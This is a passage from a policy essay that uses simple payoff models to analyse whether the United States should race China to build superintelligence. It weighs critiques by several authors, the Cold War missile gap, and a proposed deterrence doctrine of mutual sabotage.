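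Let p be the chance that China races. Restraint is worth 4 if China also holds back and nothing if it races, so on average it is worth 4 − 4p. Racing is worth 3 if China holds back and 2 if it races, which averages 3 − p. Restraint is therefore better only if p is below one third. A president who put the chance of a Chinese race at 20 per cent should hold back (3.2 against 2.8), while one who put it at 50 per cent should race (2.5 against 2).

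With these scores, the evidence about China's AGI aims ought to decide American policy, but small changes to the scores undo that result. Suppose racing alone scores 5 instead of 3, because superintelligence would be safe and enormously useful to the only country that had it. Racing is then worth 5 − 3p, which is greater than 4 − 4p whatever p is. A president should then race even if certain that China would hold back, so evidence about China's aims would not affect the decision.

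If that score is 3 again, but mutual racing scores 0 instead of 2 because two hurried programmes would probably end in a disastrous accident, then racing is worth 3 − 3p and restraint 4 − 4p. Restraint is then better at every p below 1.

Two people can therefore agree about China and disagree about racing, because they have different beliefs about what winning is worth and how dangerous racing is. Hanania makes a similar point without numbers in his reply to Aschenbrenner. He considers whether researchers can solve alignment (getting an AI to act as its makers intend) while moving fast, and whether China is focused on AI. If alignment is solvable, he sees no reason to slow down even if China is clueless about AI, since the technology would bring great benefits. China's attitude matters far more if alignment is not solvable in time. The United States could then slow down alone if China were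 clueless, but if China were focused on AI, the United States would need a deal with it to avoid a race that might doom everyone.

### What the critics' own numbers imply

Two critiques of racing contain payoff tables of this kind. The last column of the table below is simple arithmetic on their scores and does not appear in either paper. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on their numbers beyond how they rank the outcomes.

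| Scores | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Restraint is better if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the view of race advocates | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | never low enough |
| The same, after counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | never low enough |
| The same, after doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | never low enough (a tie at 0) |
| The same, after adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | below two thirds |
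| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | below eight ninths |

(The layout of Katzke and Futerman's table leaves it unclear which side gets the 2 and which the 0, but only this reading fits their argument.)

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum spend most of their paper on the dangers of racing and on doubts about what the winner would gain. But after they adjust their scores for both, racing still scores at least as well as restraint whatever the rival does. Restraint comes out ahead only in their last table, where they raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they expect cooperation and deterrence to limit the risks. They say the likelihood of such cooperation is outside the paper's scope. So their conclusion depends on Beijing's willingness to cooperate.

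In a footnote, they acknowledge that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, but they leave that out of their scores. If they had scored mutual racing below 0, restraint would have been the better choice in their third table even without Beijing's cooperation.

### What the simple model leaves out

This calculation leaves out verification. Suppose p, the probability that China is racing, is one half, so that Washington should race on the original scores. Suppose also that inspectors would catch a Chinese race half the time and never raise a false alarm. Out of 100 such situations, China would be racing in 50, and the inspectors would miss 25 of those. They would report nothing in 75 situations altogether, including those 25, so a clean report lowers p to one third, which is exactly the threshold. If inspectors caught slightly more than half of races, and reported them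 before a breakout had succeeded, restraint would be the better choice after a clean report. This example supports Katzke and Futerman's general argument that verification "could be far from perfect" and still allow cooperation.

The model also has each side choose once, whereas governments can reconsider every month. Washington could hold back for three months, see what China had done and decide again. If China had not held back, Washington would have lost three months, which is a catastrophe only if three months are decisive. Each side would also have a reason to hold back, because the other could punish it later for racing.

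The model also leaves out the possibility that one side is ahead. A country with a two-year lead can pause for six months and still be in front, so holding back while the other side races would not score 0. If it scored 2, restraint would be better at every p below 1. This holds only if the lead is real. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Scores on public tests are a rough guide to military advantage, but a lead of that size would not be enough for a long pause.

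### The cost of trusting wrongly

The best argument for racing under uncertainty is that wrongly holding back is worse than wrongly racing. On the original scores, if the United States races while China holds back, it gets 3 instead of 4. If it holds back while China races, it gets 0 instead of 2. The second loss is twice as large, so a careful government should hold back only if it thinks Chinese restraint is more than twice as likely as a Chinese race.

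If living under another country's decisive strategic advantage is much worse than that, restraint requires much more confidence that China will hold back too. With a score of −10 for holding back alone, restraint is better only when p is below one in thirteen. Hardly anyone could be that sure the Politburo would hold back, so on this reasoning Aschenbrenner's advice to assume a full Chinese effort makes sense.

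Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example of why a government might race anyway. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which could kill everyone. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers that outcome equally bad. A government that cares above all about national survival will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. They use the example to answer Nathan Sears, who argued that a threat to humanity is a threat to every nation, since no nation can outlive humanity. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but point out that a government may still think domination by a rival more likely than extinction.

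In the example, the argument also depends on the chance of losing control. If that chance is 30 per cent, the same government should hold back, even though nothing about China has changed. A government planning for the worst should consider every disaster, not only the Chinese victory it scores at −10. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would be just as bad, and mutual racing would probably produce one, then mutual racing should also score −10, which makes restraint better at every p below 1.

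Race advocates reply that an American lead would give researchers time to make the technology safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing first reduces that time. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. They add that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a country that can't risk stopping when a model fails one. A large lead would meet both objections if the leader slowed down, but it would have to do so while believing it was in a race for survival.

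### A race that provokes its rival

The chance that China races may also depend on what Washington does. If that chance is 40 per cent whatever the United States chooses, racing is worth 2.6 on the original scores and restraint 2.4, so Washington should race. But if an American race would raise the chance to 90 per cent, while restraint would leave it at 40, racing is worth only 2.1 and Washington should hold back.

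Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think something like this would happen, because American racing would persuade Chinese leaders that they had to race too. They saw no race under way in mid-2025, when governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between countries, and companies were publishing the weights of many leading models. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they don't think anyone could be certain of that.

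Like Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Futerman think that a rival falling behind might attack American data centres, so a race could provoke a war as well as a rival programme. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, and object to each:

- Beijing might not have noticed how important superintelligence is. But then the United States would have no reason to race.
- Washington might hide the project. But its construction sites and its use of electricity would probably give it away.
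- Beijing might think it could win. But that would mean a race too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

They also argue that an American project would speed up China's own if Chinese spies could steal the results, and would give Beijing more reason to attack if they couldn't.

This part of their argument probably understates how much Beijing would fear attacking the United States. They suggest that a rival might hope to keep the war limited, but Chinese leaders would have to bet their country on that hope and on their own judgement that the American project was about to succeed.

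Hanania is more worried about ideas than incentives. He recalls the political scientist John Mearsheimer telling a class in Chicago how he would go to China and explain that conflict between the two countries was practically inevitable. Hanania thought the prediction would be more likely to come true if the Chinese believed it. He thinks China has often imported Western ideas, including communism and the fears of overpopulation behind the one-child policy.

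The best reply to Hanania is that Chinese leaders have heard more than two years of American race talk since 2024, including a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project and a White House plan for "global dominance", and have not visibly started a crash programme. If talk alone could set off a Chinese sprint, there should be some sign of it by now. But this reply doesn't help race advocates much, because the same evidence suggests that p is low. It is also weak evidence of how Beijing would react to an actual American crash programme, which Congress has not funded.

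### What winning would settle

A race advocate can accept that an American race would provoke China and still argue that China would start late and lose. In the comment that Obsolete reprinted, Gwern thinks this outcome is quite likely, since "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing". Gwern then asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two.

Once China saw that AGI was possible, it would declare an emergency and start its own programme, helped by whatever it could copy or steal. Before China caught up, the United States could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, or license the technology to Beijing. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern doubts that race advocates have chosen among these options, and thinks that planning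 to ask the AGI for an idea is not serious. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and attacking Moscow would have preserved that monopoly, but nobody was going to order an attack.

Aschenbrenner argues that the leader could disarm its rivals, and Amodei that a temporary lead might become a lasting one. Both arguments require the lead to be large at the critical time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI may improve through many small steps, none of them decisive. A country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rapid self-improvement by AI systems could open a wide gap, but they argue that it would also raise the chance that no human government controlled the result.

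If a short lead would settle little for Washington, two scores in the model change. Racing alone might score 2 instead of 3, which makes restraint better whenever p is below one half. Holding back alone would also be less bad, because a short lead would settle little for Beijing too. Scoring that outcome 1 instead of 0 raises the threshold to two thirds.

A race advocate can object that the two cases differ because the Party would use a short lead more ruthlessly than an American government would. The Party's record at home makes this more plausible. But the objection is a claim about the Party's intentions and character, so it needs evidence about them, and the worst-case argument was meant to work without such evidence.

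### The missile gap

The United States has built up against an exaggerated threat before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap". A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. *Obsolete* gives the actual number of Soviet missiles as four, when the United States had dozens.

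The 1958 analysts were estimating what Soviet industry could build, and many people took this as a forecast of what it would build. Readers of Amodei's essays could easily make the same mistake about China and AI. The USCC may have had evidence it couldn't publish, but secret evidence can count against an alarm as well as for it. President Eisenhower had secret U-2 photographs that gave him reason to doubt the missile gap, and he could not show them to the public.

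The missile gap was imaginary, but belief in it had real effects. The United States deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. This looks like a race that an American mistake provoked, though Soviet leaders wanted such missiles anyway and had other reasons to build more, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

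Some people have used the same language about AI. According to Obsolete, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington think tank in November 2024 that the United States faced a "compute gap". Spending since then suggests that any such gap favours the Americans.

The comparison fails in other ways, however:

- The missile gap was a claim about numbers, and satellites could settle it. A satellite can count data centres, but it can't photograph what Xi intends to do with them.
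- Most race advocates accept that the United States is ahead and warn that it could lose its lead. They are right that China is close behind, because anyone can download and test its best open models, while the Soviet missiles of 1960 mostly did not exist.
- Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Beijing has mostly played down any interest in AGI.

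The missile gap is therefore a good reason to ask for evidence before starting a crash programme. But it can't show that today's fears are false, because some alarms are justified.

### Deterring Beijing without trusting it

Alexandr Wang signed two quite different accounts of the contest within two months. In Scale AI's letter of January 2025, he told Trump that the country was in "a new kind of technological arms race" and listed steps on spending, jobs, government data, energy and testing to "win the AI war". He doesn't consider how Beijing might respond to them. He told Albergotti that he acted because the new White House planned to support technology aggressively and wanted the industry's advice.

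In March Wang published a paper with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes replacing the goal of winning the race to superintelligence with deterrence. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any country sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project by secretly corrupting its training runs, by open cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make such threats predictable by stating in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside.

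The strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose does not depend on a theory of the Party's character. They write that states compete "not from a desire for dominance" but to protect themselves, and they expect Beijing to behave like any other government that wants to survive. For that reason they reject the Manhattan Project that the USCC proposes. They picture a compound in the American desert, easily visible to satellites and with many Chinese citizens among its researchers, and write that China "would not sit idle" while the US finished it. They don't think a voluntary pause would work either, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could yet verify compliance.

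The paper doesn't wholly contradict Wang's letter, since a country can compete hard to build chips and drones without trying to gain sole control of superintelligence. Wang still spoke of a race in April 2025, when he told a House committee what the United States must do to stay ahead of China in an "emerging global race" (Wang 2025, *Statement by Alexandr Wang*).

In the model, deterrence has much the same effect as a long lead. If the United States could disable a Chinese project, holding back alone would score more than 0. If it scored 2, restraint would be better at every p below 1, and Washington would not need to guess Beijing's aims. But both governments would need to believe that a bid for superintelligence would bring sabotage, and each would need to know roughly what the other was building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect these conditions to become harder to meet. Better algorithms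 and chips may make giant data centres unnecessary, and stronger computer security may leave missiles as the only way to stop a project. A government might then bomb a data centre because it had misjudged what was running inside.

Governments may also be unwilling to carry out such threats. Hendrycks and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.
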